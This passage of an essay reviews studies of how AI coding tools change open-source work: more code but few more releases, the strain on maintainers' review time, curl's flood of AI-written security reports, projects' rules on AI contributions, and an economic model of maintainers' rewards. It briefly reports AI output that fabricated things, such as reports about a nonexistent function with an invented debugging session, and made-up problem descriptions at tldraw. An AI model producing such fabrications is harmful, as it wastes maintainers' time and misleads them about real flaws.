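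Becker and colleagues consider even these estimates unreliable. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and others held back tasks for the same reason. The study therefore probably missed the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. Becker and colleagues think AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but they can't say how much more.

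METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem of participants refusing to work without AI by giving it to everyone. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a small pilot, and participants could check whether a change had worked by timing the program. Few of a maintainer's decisions are that easy to check.

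### Far more code, slightly more releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what happens to the extra code. It covers more than 100,000 GitHub developers between 2022 and 2026, combining public records with Microsoft's internal data on who used which tools. The paper distinguishes three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a programmer types; synchronous agents, which edit files while the programmer watches; and asynchronous agents, which work alone and return a finished pull request.

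People often try a new tool when they are about to do a lot of programming, so a simple before-and-after comparison would exaggerate its effect. Demirer and colleagues instead used a matched event study, which compares similar people around the date when one of them adopts something. They matched each adopter with a developer from the same week one year earlier who had been about as active over the preceding twelve weeks. Using the earlier year reduced the risk that the comparison developers were privately using AI too. The two groups had followed similar trends before the adopters got the tool.

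Autocomplete raised the number of commits, which are saved sets of related changes, by about 40 percent. With synchronous agents as well the increase was 140 percent, and with all three generations it was 180 percent. The effect was very different at other stages of the work:

| Measure of output | Level with all three generations of tools, as a multiple of the level without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
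| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

These figures imply roughly seven times as many lines per pull request and thirteen times as many per release. The larger pull requests add to reviewers' work.

The exact sizes of these gains are uncertain. Field experiments with autocomplete found a gain of about 26 percent, less than the 40 percent Demirer and colleagues found. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI raised online code contributions by only 3.6 percent, mostly before agents were widely used. The finding that gains shrink from one stage to the next is more reliable than any single figure, because Demirer and colleagues measured every stage with the same method.

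### Why the gains shrink

Their explanation is that each stage combines the output of the previous stage with people's work. More code is of little use to a project whose members have no more time to review it, decide what belongs in the next release and prepare that release. Suppose AI multiplies the supply of code by *A* while people's work at the next stage stays the same. In their model, that stage's output rises by a factor of

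[*θA<sup>ρ</sup>* + (1 − *θ*)]<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>, where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *θ* is the percentage by which the stage's output initially rises when it receives 1 percent more code. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily code can replace people's work. When *σ* is zero, the two are used in fixed proportions, like cars and steering wheels. Demirer and colleagues estimate *σ* at 0.25, which makes *ρ* equal to −3.

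If *θ* is 0.5, for example, doubling the supply of code raises the next stage's output by 21 percent. Multiplying it by ten raises output by 26 percent, and so does an unlimited supply. After another stage of the same kind, that 26 percent gain shrinks to 10 percent. A tool that made reviewing or releasing slightly easier could therefore increase the output of finished software more than a much better tool for writing code.

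Demirer and colleagues chose the 0.25 to fit the shrinking gains, so it is not independent proof of this explanation. Developers may also prefer to put more into each release instead of publishing more often, which a count of releases would miss.

In June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and programmers who had been using it went back to an older model, usually Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard found that the amount of work they got merged into projects hardly changed, according to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026). Starting to use an agent at all made much more difference than having a better one. These results are consistent with the idea that something other than writing code limits output, although the interruption was short and Opus 4.8 was already a capable model.

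### New apps, packages and a rival to Photoshop

Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new applications has risen since mid-2025, sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise on any of the four platforms. A growing share of new applications did not reach even a modest audience.

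The new applications may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. Download counts also leave out programs that companies write for themselves, which Raymond thought made up most code. A program with only one user can be worth having if it took an afternoon to make.

Package registries show faster growth too. Malo and colleagues counted new packages each month and took February 2025 as the arrival of coding agents. On PyPI, the main registry for Python, the monthly count grew by 1 percent a year in the two years before that date and has grown by 23 percent a year since. On crates.io, the registry for Rust, the rate rose from 19 to 123 percent a year.

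The comparison looks less dramatic over a longer period. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the number of new packages grew by 26 percent a year on PyPI and 39 percent on crates.io. PyPI has only returned to roughly its old rate, while the rate on crates.io has roughly tripled. The acceleration remains when counting only packages with more than one release, so abandoned first attempts do not explain it. But Malo and colleagues warn that spam, changes in registry rules or a different mix of developers could have contributed, and the date that best marks the change differs between registries.

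Malo and colleagues' most striking example is the Craft suite, an open-source project whose developers began twelve programs between 30 September and 7 October 2026 to compete with Photoshop, Word, AutoCAD and other commercial products. Within twelve days it had 2.6 million lines of code, and at least 61 percent of its commits named an AI as co-author. Reading the code at 500 lines an hour would take more than two and a half years of full-time work. The project's own roadmaps class all twelve programs as alpha or earlier and give them a median score of 50 percent for readiness for real work. Malo and colleagues chose the project because it was unusually fast, so it is weak evidence about typical projects.

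### Which costs have fallen

Checking code has become cheaper where a computer can do it, because an agent can run a program's tests, read the errors and try again without anyone watching. But tests catch only the mistakes that someone thought to test for. Malo and colleagues cite a case in which a physicist supervising an agent found an invalid physical calculation in code that had passed its numerical tests. Finding the error still required the physicist's knowledge, which was no cheaper than before.

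Agents are also weaker at tasks where success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This weakness may not last, because the newest models had improved from clearly below METR's standard to about level with it within a year.

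The evidence on integration is less encouraging. Malo and colleagues cite one benchmark in which agents struggled to configure and connect the parts of large business systems, and a study of open-source projects in which an AI assistant brought more contributions but also more coordination work. Running costs need not change much, because a program written by an agent still needs a server and uses no AI when it runs unless its makers build that in.

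AI may save time at first but add maintenance work later. Malo and colleagues report that He and colleagues (2026) studied Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and found an early gain in development speed along with a lasting rise in code complexity. Complex code is harder to understand and change, so maintaining it may use up some of the time saved in writing it. Better agents might simplify old code as readily as they write new code, but counts of commits and packages cannot show whether they are doing so.

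"Code is cheap" therefore fairly describes the first version of a self-contained program, especially one that a computer can test. If only the author will use the program and a failure would do little harm, writing the code may have been nearly all the work, and AI has removed almost all of it. But the maintainer of a package that thousands of other programs depend on still has to judge which changes are safe and repair the ones that were not.

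## Whether maintainers can check what others can now produce cheaply

Suppose a maintainer has time to review 20 changes a week. If 20 arrive and half are usable, the maintainer merges 10. Now suppose AI makes changes so easy to write that 200 arrive, and 5 percent are usable. The project still receives 10 usable changes, but a maintainer who reviews 20 at random will find only one on average.

The maintainer misses the other nine because they don't know which changes are usable. If triage, sorting promising submissions from hopeless ones, became ten times faster, the maintainer could go through all 200 and find all 10 again. Even a filter that wrongly discarded a tenth of the usable changes and kept a tenth of the others would help. It would leave 28 changes, 9 of them usable, and the maintainer would find about six by reviewing 20 of those. A maintainer could also read only the changes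 from people who had sent good work before. That might bring back all 10 without new technology, but no newcomer would ever get a change accepted.

If checking has become the limit, as Benkler's conditions for peer production imply, the records of real projects should show it.

### Pull requests in 2025

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, July 2026) compares the flood of plausible but poor contributions to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone sends a website so many requests that it can't serve real visitors. The study covers 294 popular GitHub projects with 1.2 million pull requests between January 2023 and December 2025. A statistical model fitted to weekly figures from 2023 and 2024 forecast what 2025 would have looked like if nothing had changed. The table gives the difference between the forecast and what happened. Multiplying the first two changes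 together gives the last column.

| Contributors | Pull requests | Share merged | Implied number merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +6.8% | −1.1% | +5.7% |
| Recurring | +6.9% | −3.5% | +3.2% |
| One-time | +5.8% | −18.2% | −13.4% |

These projects merged more changes than forecast, so their maintainers were not in the position of the maintainer in the illustration, at least up to the end of 2025. The damage was concentrated among one-time contributors, people who sent a project only one pull request or issue (a bug report or request). Maintainers would normally have merged about half of these contributors' pull requests, but in 2025 they merged about 41 percent.

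A surge in pull requests can't explain that drop, because one-time contributors sent only about 25 more a week than forecast across all 294 projects, or about one extra per project every twelve weeks. Either their changes got worse or maintainers became less willing to accept changes from strangers. Afroz and colleagues could not see who had used AI, so they can't separate the two explanations.

The sizes of these effects are also uncertain. Recurring contributors sent about 95 percent of the pull requests, and their merge rate fell by about three percentage points, but the overall rate fell by only one. Separate models produced the two forecasts, so they need not agree, but a gap that large suggests neither is precise. A few big projects may also dominate the totals. Weekly pull requests to Kibana, Elastic's data-charting program, rose from 364 in 2024 to 545 in 2025, an increase equal to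 a third of the excess across the whole sample.

Maintainers describe something much worse than a 7 percent increase. Maintainers of the Godot game engine reported exhaustion and low morale, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Code Overwhelms Open Source Maintainers, Causing Burnout* (2026). The maintainers of FastAPI, a Python tool for building web services, call low-effort AI submissions a denial-of-service attack on human effort. Counting pull requests may miss much of the problem because it ignores their length. *To Ban or not to Ban?* describes how a senior developer of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, made a 19,000-line change with an AI agent. Reading it at 500 lines an hour would take 38 hours, but it counts as one pull request, the same as a spelling correction. More than 80 developers signed a petition asking Node.js to ban AI-assisted contributions.

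Afroz and colleagues worry most about recruitment. Projects find their future maintainers among newcomers, and mentors told them that AI hides what a newcomer has misunderstood. A mentor could once see from a clumsy patch where its author was confused, and help. One mentor now asks whether to "bond with Claude or Gemini" instead. Several groups under the Python project had taken a year off from mentoring because of burnout.

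This mechanism is plausible, but the study did not measure whether newcomers stay. Its figures for one-time contributors don't show retention either, since anyone who came back would count as recurring.

### How maintainers spend their time

*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey, published in October, of 234 contributors and maintainers. On average, they estimated that about a quarter of incoming pull requests were low quality or AI-generated. The estimate was close to a third in projects with more than 50 contributors, so having more reviewers evidently did not solve the problem. Maintainers of those projects worried more about burnout than about the quality of the code.

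However, the survey question put excellent patches written with AI in the same category as useless ones, so the answers don't show how much of the queue is bad.

Respondents who used AI estimated that it roughly halved the time they spent writing code and cut their reviewing time by more than 40 percent. If these estimates are right, a programmer could write twice as much in an hour and review about 1.7 times as much, so reviewing would nearly keep up. But one in five said AI slowed them down on the most complex tasks, and more respondents said that new contributors needed extra mentoring than said they needed less.

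Maintainers may not use the time AI saves them for reviewing either. GitHub gave its AI assistant, Copilot, free to maintainers of the most popular projects. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Manuel Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) used this as a natural experiment, comparing maintainers just above the cut-off with similar maintainers just below it. Access raised the share of their activity that went to coding by about 12 percent and lowered the share that went to project management by about 25 percent.

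This makes economic sense because when people can produce more in an hour of coding, they give up more by spending that hour reading other people's code. The maintainers everyone else relies on for reviews therefore have a reason to review less. The experiment covered an early tool that mainly helped people write code, and a tool that helped equally with reviewing might not have the same effect.

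### From invented flaws to real ones at curl

The best-documented case concerns security reports. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a program for transferring data over the internet that has billions of installations. For six years the project ran a bug bounty, which paid people who found security flaws and so gave outsiders a reason to search difficult code. Before AI-generated reports became common, about one report in six described a real flaw.

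By 2025, people were sending the curl project vulnerability reports that an AI had written and nobody had checked. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides for a technical meeting, describes one of them. The report was about a flaw in a function that did not exist, and it included a made-up debugging session, with invented memory contents, for a crash that never happened. Because the report was polite and confident, a maintainer had to investigate before rejecting it. The share of valid reports fell to between one in twenty and one in thirty, and curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

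Within months the fake reports had almost disappeared. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that by April about 16 percent of reports described confirmed vulnerabilities, roughly the old rate. Stenberg said that same month that curl was getting more and more good reports, almost all of them made with AI (Zorz).

By October, Stenberg was calling the situation "high-quality chaos". Reports kept coming at a high rate and few were slop, but each took hours or days to assess. AI tools were very good at finding bugs and much weaker at judging whether a bug threatened anyone's security. Several people often ran the same tools and reported the same bug. Few reports included a fix, although fixing a confirmed flaw was usually quick.

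Maintainers can have more work when a larger share of the reports they receive are real. Suppose a fake report takes one hour to refute and a real one takes eight hours to understand. A batch of 24 reports with one real flaw takes 31 hours, and a batch of 24 with four real flaws takes 52. The second batch takes less time per real flaw, 13 hours instead of 31, but the maintainer needs another 21 hours to get through it.

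It is hard to tell why the slop at curl stopped, because ending the bounty removed the incentive to send fakes at the same time as AI models were improving. Evidence from other projects suggests that the better models were at least part of the reason.

### Bug reports in a hundred other projects

Liu and colleagues examined 120,918 bug reports to 101 projects between January 2024 and September 2026. They used an AI model to label the reports and had people settle cases where a second model's label differed. The share of reports that visibly involved AI rose from 0.7 percent in 2024 to 8.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. The true share is probably higher because some people don't mention that they used AI.

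Among the reports that maintainers judged, the valid share rose by about five percentage points a quarter. Over the whole period, these reports were about as likely to be valid as other reports to the same project in the same quarter. The total number of bug reports to these projects stayed fairly stable.

Maintainers treated reports differently depending on whether a person or an AI first noticed the problem. When a person ran into a fault and used AI to describe it, maintainers did more work on the report than on an ordinary one. When an AI found the fault first, fewer than one report in five received any reply. Of 160 such reports that closed within 90 days, 96 closed without a clear verdict, and 71 of those had no comments.

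Ignoring these reports is a crude form of triage. A fault that has already affected a user is more likely to affect others than a theoretical one, so checking it first is reasonable. But the maintainers are presumably leaving some real flaws unexamined, which is the loss described in the opening illustration.

Security reports are harder to ignore, and many can arrive at once. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). Some projects were now getting hundreds at a time, and each report could take two to eight hours to handle. At two hours each, 100 reports would take one person five weeks of full-time work.

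The sender can do much of this checking instead. Liu and colleagues submitted 53 reports of bugs that AI had found. Before sending each one, they confirmed that the bug still occurred in the latest version, checked their test for mistakes and named someone to answer questions. Maintainers accepted 37 and rejected 2, and had not decided on most of the rest. AI can therefore supply useful reports if someone does this work first, but most senders have little reason to do it.

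### Bans, disclosure and vouching

Projects have responded with rules about AI, which two studies have catalogued. *To Ban or not to Ban?* covers 67 prominent projects and communities as of February 2026. It classes 14 as mainly prohibiting AI contributions, 40 as allowing them under special conditions, and 13 as relying on the same quality standards for everyone. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) found that, of 209 projects, 42 prohibit AI contributions, 34 regulate them, and 133 allow them or have no clear position.

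Both studies looked for projects that had already written a policy, so their counts don't show how common bans are. Robles and German cite an earlier search of 1,000 leading GitHub projects that found a policy in only 118. In the Linux Foundation survey, a third of projects formally allowed AI-assisted work and a tenth banned it. The analyst firm RedMonk describes the great majority of projects as undecided.

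Of the 42 projects with bans, 34 cite the burden on maintainers, the most common reason. Almost as many cite code quality, and 24 cite copyright. An AI model may reproduce code from its training data, and a contributor can't know whether the licence permits that. QEMU, a program that lets one kind of computer imitate another, refuses AI-generated code for this reason.

Disclosure rules are milder and require contributors to say whether AI helped, so that maintainers know how closely to review the work. These rules depend on honesty, and about one in five developers in the Linux Foundation survey never mention their use of AI. All 34 projects that regulate AI in Robles and German's sample therefore also expect contributors to understand what they send and be able to explain it. This requirement restores some of the effort that used to discourage careless submissions, although an agent can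 also write the explanation.

Some projects limit the pull requests that maintainers have to review. Jaeger, a tool for tracing faults across many connected programs, limits how many pull requests a new contributor may have open at once. PyTorch, which programmers use to build AI models, requires each pull request to address an issue that is ready for work. This rule lets maintainers turn down an unwanted feature before anyone sends them thousands of lines of code for it.

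Vouching goes further by checking the person first. A system called Vouch lets a project accept contributions only from people a trusted member has endorsed, and projects can share their lists. This would work well in the opening illustration if the 10 good changes came from known people. But maintainers seem reluctant to use such systems. Afroz and colleagues surveyed 229 practitioners and found that 39 percent were likely to require endorsement or proof of identity, while 73 percent were likely to require stricter automatic tests.

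A few projects now refuse all pull requests from outsiders. The makers of tldraw, a drawing tool, close them automatically, and describe this as temporary until GitHub provides better ways to manage them. Part of the trouble came from within the project. RedMonk recounts that tldraw's Steve Ruiz had used AI to write hasty descriptions of problems, some of which the AI had made up. Contributors then gave those descriptions to their own AI tools and submitted the resulting code. In *The value of open source*, Bleasel (2026) says that a growing number of maintainers have stopped accepting pull requests.

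The maintainers of NumPy, Matplotlib and several other Python libraries refuse the kind of AI output that takes people longest to check. They accept code that people wrote with AI, provided they disclose it, but refuse bug reports worded by AI. Robles and German explain that maintainers can test code, whereas an imaginary bug looks just like a real one until somebody has tried to reproduce it.

### Patches, checked reports and proofs

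Some maintainers think AI is already reducing their work. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building text-based command windows, estimates that about 80 percent of the pull requests he receives involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he recalls that early AI fixes hid the symptoms of a fault without repairing it, but says that over the past year they have become roughly right.

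SwiftTerm users used to send de Icaza complaints, and he fixed the problems if he had a free evening. Now they can use AI to send a patch with the complaint. For him, AI has moved work from the maintainer to the user, the reverse of what happens with slop. Some people still paste his comments into a chatbot and send back whatever it produces, which can enrage a maintainer even if it happens only occasionally. But his experience shows that a high share of AI contributions need not mean a high share of bad ones, although SwiftTerm is only one project and he knows it well enough to recognise a good patch quickly.

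GitHub and its owner Microsoft have tried paying specialists to do the checking. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), an AI model scanned the code, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven researchers confirmed each flaw by hand and proposed a fix. They spent an average of about two days on each project.

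By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and released 14 of the fixes. This is a good result, but it depended on skilled labour that Microsoft paid for, and the six projects already received money from a GitHub security fund. The other 44 flaws were still open, even though the reports had been checked and came with suggested fixes. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program, said that reading and understanding an ordinary security report had taken 30 minutes to an hour before repair could begin. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library, said that the bottleneck was now maintainers' limited time to fix flaws rather than the work of finding them.

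The backlog is much larger where AI has searched more widely. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that maintainers had been told about. That is about 4 percent fixed, against 56 percent in the GitHub pilot. Some reports may have been recent, and the ledger may not record every repair, but the difference is large enough to suggest that much of the work on these flaws remains.

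Machine-checked proof could remove some of that work. A test runs a program on particular inputs, while a proof can cover every input of a given kind. A small, trusted program checks each step of the proof, so a maintainer doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote it or read the whole proof. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic reports that it and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs. Proofs like these used to be rare because they took experts so long. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

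A proof covers only the property someone chose to state. One of Anthropic's proofs shows that certain test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That rules out a dangerous class of faults, but a program without memory errors can still give the wrong answer. A maintainer therefore has to decide whether the stated property is the right one, which is usually much quicker than reading all the code.

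### Which part of the shortage will last

Maintainers reviewing a change must decide at least whether the code works and whether the project should take it on. The shortage of time for checking whether code works is probably temporary, because AI bug reports have become more accurate, proofs can replace some reading, and maintainers are using AI themselves. Liu and colleagues found visible AI involvement in 0.07 percent of maintainers' replies to bug reports in 2024 and 6.9 percent in August 2026, although five projects accounted for most of the 2026 total. In the Linux Foundation survey, three-quarters of maintainers used AI to help vet contributions.

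Deciding whether a feature belongs in a project is harder to speed up than checking whether it works. A working feature may still make the program more confusing, duplicate something another contributor is building or commit the project to years of support. Whether to accept it depends on what the maintainers want the project to become. An AI could summarise the arguments, and maintainers could let it decide, but they would then be giving up control rather than reviewing faster. Some will probably let an AI decide on small repairs, where the aim is clear and a mistake is easy to undo.

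This second shortage may even get worse as code becomes easier to produce. When a feature took a month to write, few people proposed one, and maintainers seldom had to refuse finished work. Now they may have to refuse it every day. The evidence up to late 2026 supports a weaker version of the prediction from Benkler's conditions: checking limits how much projects gain from AI, and maintainers in some projects have been unable to keep up with it, but the broadest data do not show that projects are merging less than before.

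### What closed doors do to a commons

A project that refuses outside pull requests is still open source, because anyone may use its code, change it and publish a fork. But outsiders can no longer contribute changes to the shared version. In Benkler's theory, much of the advantage of peer production comes from letting strangers choose tasks that suit them. A project that turns them away gives up that advantage and works more like a small firm that gives its product away.

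Turning away newcomers may change little from week to week for a package with one maintainer and few contributors, but it risks leaving nobody ready to take over. Suppose one newcomer in a hundred eventually becomes a maintainer, and a project needs a new maintainer every two years. It then needs about 50 newcomers a year. Turning them away saves reviewing time immediately, but the shortage becomes visible only when the current maintainers start to leave.

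The makers of the Zig programming language treat reviewing a newcomer's first patch as an investment in the person. Correcting the patch may take more time than it is worth, but its author may learn enough to become a trusted contributor. Zig bans AI contributions because correcting an AI's work teaches the newcomer nothing. LLVM, a set of tools for building programming languages, forbids AI on issues reserved for beginners, because those issues are meant to teach someone, but does not reject it elsewhere.

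Some projects may lift their bans on AI as checking gets easier. Of the 42 projects with bans in Robles and German's sample, 18 were mainly concerned with quality, and better models or proofs could lead them to reconsider. Another 16 were mainly worried about copyright, which depends more on courts than on reviewers. The remaining 8 objected to AI on ethical grounds, such as its use of energy or of other people's work without their consent, and faster review would not resolve those objections.

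## Whether AI cuts off the rewards that maintainers depend on

Maintainers who keep up with reviewing still need a reason to do it. Some of their reasons come from users, who read the documentation, report bugs, thank the author or buy something the author sells. Much of this contact disappears when people use the software through AI. When a programmer asks a coding agent for a web page, the agent chooses and installs the packages, and the programmer may never learn their names.

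Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), the economists Whitacre was answering, built a mathematical model of what happens when many people use packages through AI, which they call "vibe coding". In the model, open source shrinks if maintainers' rewards come only from people who use their packages directly. This is a narrower result than the paper's title, *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, suggests.

### How the model works

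A developer in the model first pays a cost, Φ, to write a package, without knowing how good it will be. Its quality, *q*, is a random draw from a Pareto distribution, in which most packages are mediocre and a few are excellent:

Pr(*q* > *x*) = *x*<sup>−*γ*</sup>, for *x* ≥ 1

Koren and colleagues set *γ* at 3, which makes one package in eight more than twice as good as the worst possible package, and one in a thousand more than ten times as good.

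Once the developer knows the package's quality, they decide whether to publish it. Publishing has a fixed cost, *τ*, and brings a reward, *π*, for each user. Koren and colleagues count money, reputation and job offers as rewards. Better packages attract more users, and their advantage grows with how readily users switch between packages, *σ*. With *σ* at 1.5, a package twice as good as another gets 2.8 times as many users. Developers publish only the packages that will attract enough users for the total reward to cover *τ*.

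Developers keep starting packages until the expected reward, minus the cost of publishing, only just covers the cost of writing. Writing costs less when existing software is more useful, because developers build new packages out of old ones. The strength of this effect is *β*, which Koren and colleagues set at one-third, so if existing software becomes 10 percent more useful, a new package costs about 3 percent less to write. More packages therefore make writing cheaper, which leads to more packages, and this loop can also run in reverse.

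With these values, developers as a group spend half their total reward on writing and half on publishing. Suppose there are 100,000 users, each worth $10 to developers, for a total reward of $1 million. If a package costs $250 to write and $1,000 to publish, developers write 2,000 packages and publish the best 500.

### When developers have agents but users still visit

The share of users who reach packages through AI is *v*. It depends on how useful a package is through an agent compared with direct use, *ζ*, and on how readily people switch between the two, *θ*:

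*v* = *ζ<sup>θ</sup>* / (1 + *ζ<sup>θ</sup>*)

If *θ* is 3 and agents make packages about a third more useful, 70 percent of users choose the agent, which is the share Koren and colleagues use as their main illustration.

Under the paper's short-run assumption, developers write software with agents while everyone else still uses packages directly. Agents then make existing packages (1 − *v*)<sup>−1/*θ*</sup> times as useful to developers, or 1.49 times when *v* is 0.7. This lowers the cost of writing a package by about 12 percent, and slightly more once the extra software feeds back into production. In the example, the cost falls from $250 to $215 and developers write 2,325 packages instead of 2,000.

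They still publish only 500 packages. The new packages compete for the same users, so a package has to be better than before to earn back the cost of publishing it. The average published package improves by about 5 percent, and users gain by the same amount.

Some evidence is consistent with this. Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools raised the number of projects more than the number of releases. Lefrere and colleagues found that public projects that stayed active after ChatGPT's release received more contributions and more stars, which are GitHub's version of bookmarks. They suggest that people who can get code from an AI will bother with a public project only if it is good. But stars measure attention better than quality, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

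### When users stop visiting

In the long run, users turn to agents as well. Koren and colleagues first assume that developers earn nothing from AI-mediated use, so the reward falls in proportion to direct use:

*π* = *π*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *v*)

Here *π*<sub>0</sub> is the reward per user before AI. With *v* at 0.7, the total reward in the example falls from $1 million to $300,000. Half of that still goes to publishing, which costs $1,000 a package, so developers publish 150 packages, 30 percent of the old number.

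In the model, writing a package costs about $291, 16 percent more than before, even though developers now have agents. This is because agents assemble programs from existing packages, and there are now far fewer to choose from. The other $150,000 therefore pays for only 516 new packages, or 26 percent of the old number. Average quality falls to 95 percent of its former level because developers with fewer competitors can publish slightly worse work.

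Users' benefit depends on the quality of packages, how easy they are to use and how many there are. Compared with before AI, changes in these multiply users' benefit by 0.95, 1.49 and 0.45 respectively, or 0.64 overall. Users therefore lose about a third of their benefit, even though each remaining package is much easier to use.

The reward has such a large effect because developers depend on it entirely, whereas AI reduces only part of the cost of writing software. In the model, a 10 percent improvement in the usefulness of software raises the number of packages written by less than 4 percent, while a 10 percent cut in the reward lowers it by about 12 percent. When *v* is 0.7, the reward could fall by 11 percent before developers wrote fewer packages than they used to, but it falls by 70 percent.

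### The share of the reward that does not depend on visits

Few maintainers depend on direct users for everything. Koren and colleagues therefore let a share of the reward, *α*, come from sources that do not depend on how people reach a package, such as foundation grants and contracts with large companies. If AI-mediated users contribute nothing to the rest, the reward becomes

*π* = *π*<sub>0</sub>[1 − (1 − *α*)*v*]

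If half the reward is independent in this sense, the other half falls by 70 percent and developers keep 65 percent of the total. Developers will write as many packages as before only if *α* is at least 0.84.

Much of the disagreement about whether open source is outside the market is then about the size of *α*. Someone who thinks maintainers give software away for its own sake should expect a high *α*, while someone who thinks they do it to find customers or employers should expect a low one.

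However, *α* measures independence from users' visits, which is narrower than independence from the market. Intel pays its engineers to work on Linux whether or not anyone reads the Linux documentation, so their salaries count towards *α* even though they are market income. A high *α* would therefore contradict the claim that maintainers earn their living by attracting attention, but it would not establish sense 4, that production does not depend on market income or demand.

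The threshold of 0.84 can also be misleading, because it concerns the number of packages developers write, and users could be better off with fewer packages. The results below come from solving the model's equations for other values of *α*, with *v* at 0.7. All are percentages of the level before AI.

| *α* | Packages written | Packages published | Average quality | Benefit to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
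| 0 | 26 | 30 | 95 | 64 |
| 0.35 | 54 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 68 | 65 | 101 | 114 |
| 0.84 | 100 | 89 | 104 | 144 |
| 1 | 116 | 100 | 105 | 157 |

Users break even when only about 35 percent of the reward doesn't depend on visits. If half doesn't, developers write a third fewer packages, but users still gain 14 percent because agents make the remaining packages much easier to use. The model's results are therefore less alarming for users than the 0.84 figure taken alone.

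Users would still gain more if maintainers' rewards did not fall. Koren and colleagues calculate that writing software costs developers only about a thousandth of what it is worth to users. Developers ignore most of the benefit to users when deciding whether to write a package, so there were too few packages even before AI.

Nobody has measured *α* for open source as a whole. Koren and colleagues think company and foundation funding makes up well under 84 percent of the reward in many parts of open source. Companies spend enough on open source that the independent part of the reward is large in dollars, but the spending figures don't establish its share of the total.

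### Whether a business model dies or open source does

Whitacre accepts the model's mechanism and says the troubles of one company, Tailwind Labs, dramatically proved the economists right. But he denies that open source is a business model, so he prefers to say that Tailwind Labs *subsidised* its free project, where the economists would say "sustained".

In the model's terms, Whitacre thinks that *α* is high, or that donors and governments could make it high. He is right about the paper's title, since the model describes the decline of open source under one way of rewarding developers. But a subsidy pays for somebody's working hours, so when it ends, the project still has its code and licence but may have nobody left to maintain it. Whitacre evidently worries about this too, since he agrees with the economists that AI makes new sources of funding more urgent.

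Bleasel divides people who publish code into those who want to build a business, those who want to look like contributors and those who do it for love. He thinks AI mostly threatens the first group. Koren and colleagues' model implies that the second group is exposed too, because people who publish code to be seen need others to look at it.

### Enjoyment, duty and thanks

The third group's safety depends on whether love counts towards *α*. The sense of duty does, because a maintainer who wants to be useful can be just as useful to people who arrive through an agent, and can still see from download counts that the package is helping someone.

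The pleasure of programming does not depend on users, so it fits the model better as a lower cost of writing. In the model, the number of packages that developers publish depends on the reward and the cost of publishing, but not on the cost of writing. If programming became so enjoyable that its cost halved, developers in the example would write many more packages but still publish 500, though these would be better. Enjoyment would increase the number of published packages only if it extended to publishing tasks, such as packaging the code and writing instructions for strangers, which fewer people find fun.

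Thanks and recognition depend much more on contact with users. Koren and colleagues include such non-financial rewards in their model. A blog post, *Will “Vibe Coding” Kill Open Source?*, overlooks them when it objects that the vast majority of maintainers earn nothing from users and so have nothing to lose. Yet the post itself goes on to describe the loss of one such reward. People used to tell a maintainer that a library had saved them, and now they may not know they are using it. The post also quotes a maintainer who feels that programmers no longer respect good code, because nobody can tell whether its author worked hard on it.

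In *Who Is Open Source About?*, Lefkowitz (2026) describes open source as a web of lasting relationships, with obligations and benefits that people rarely spell out. Lefkowitz rejects the idea that a maintainer simply gives a gift to a user who has no right to complain. If Lefkowitz is right, an AI agent that comes between maintainer and user removes something of value even when neither would have paid the other.

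Lakhani and Wolf's survey suggests that this loss alone would not drive most contributors away, since few gave reputation as a reason for contributing. AI may reduce recruitment more than it weakens existing contributors' motivation. Many people start contributing because they need the software themselves, and if an agent works around a fault for them, they have less reason to visit the project and become contributors. The model omits this effect because its users never contribute.

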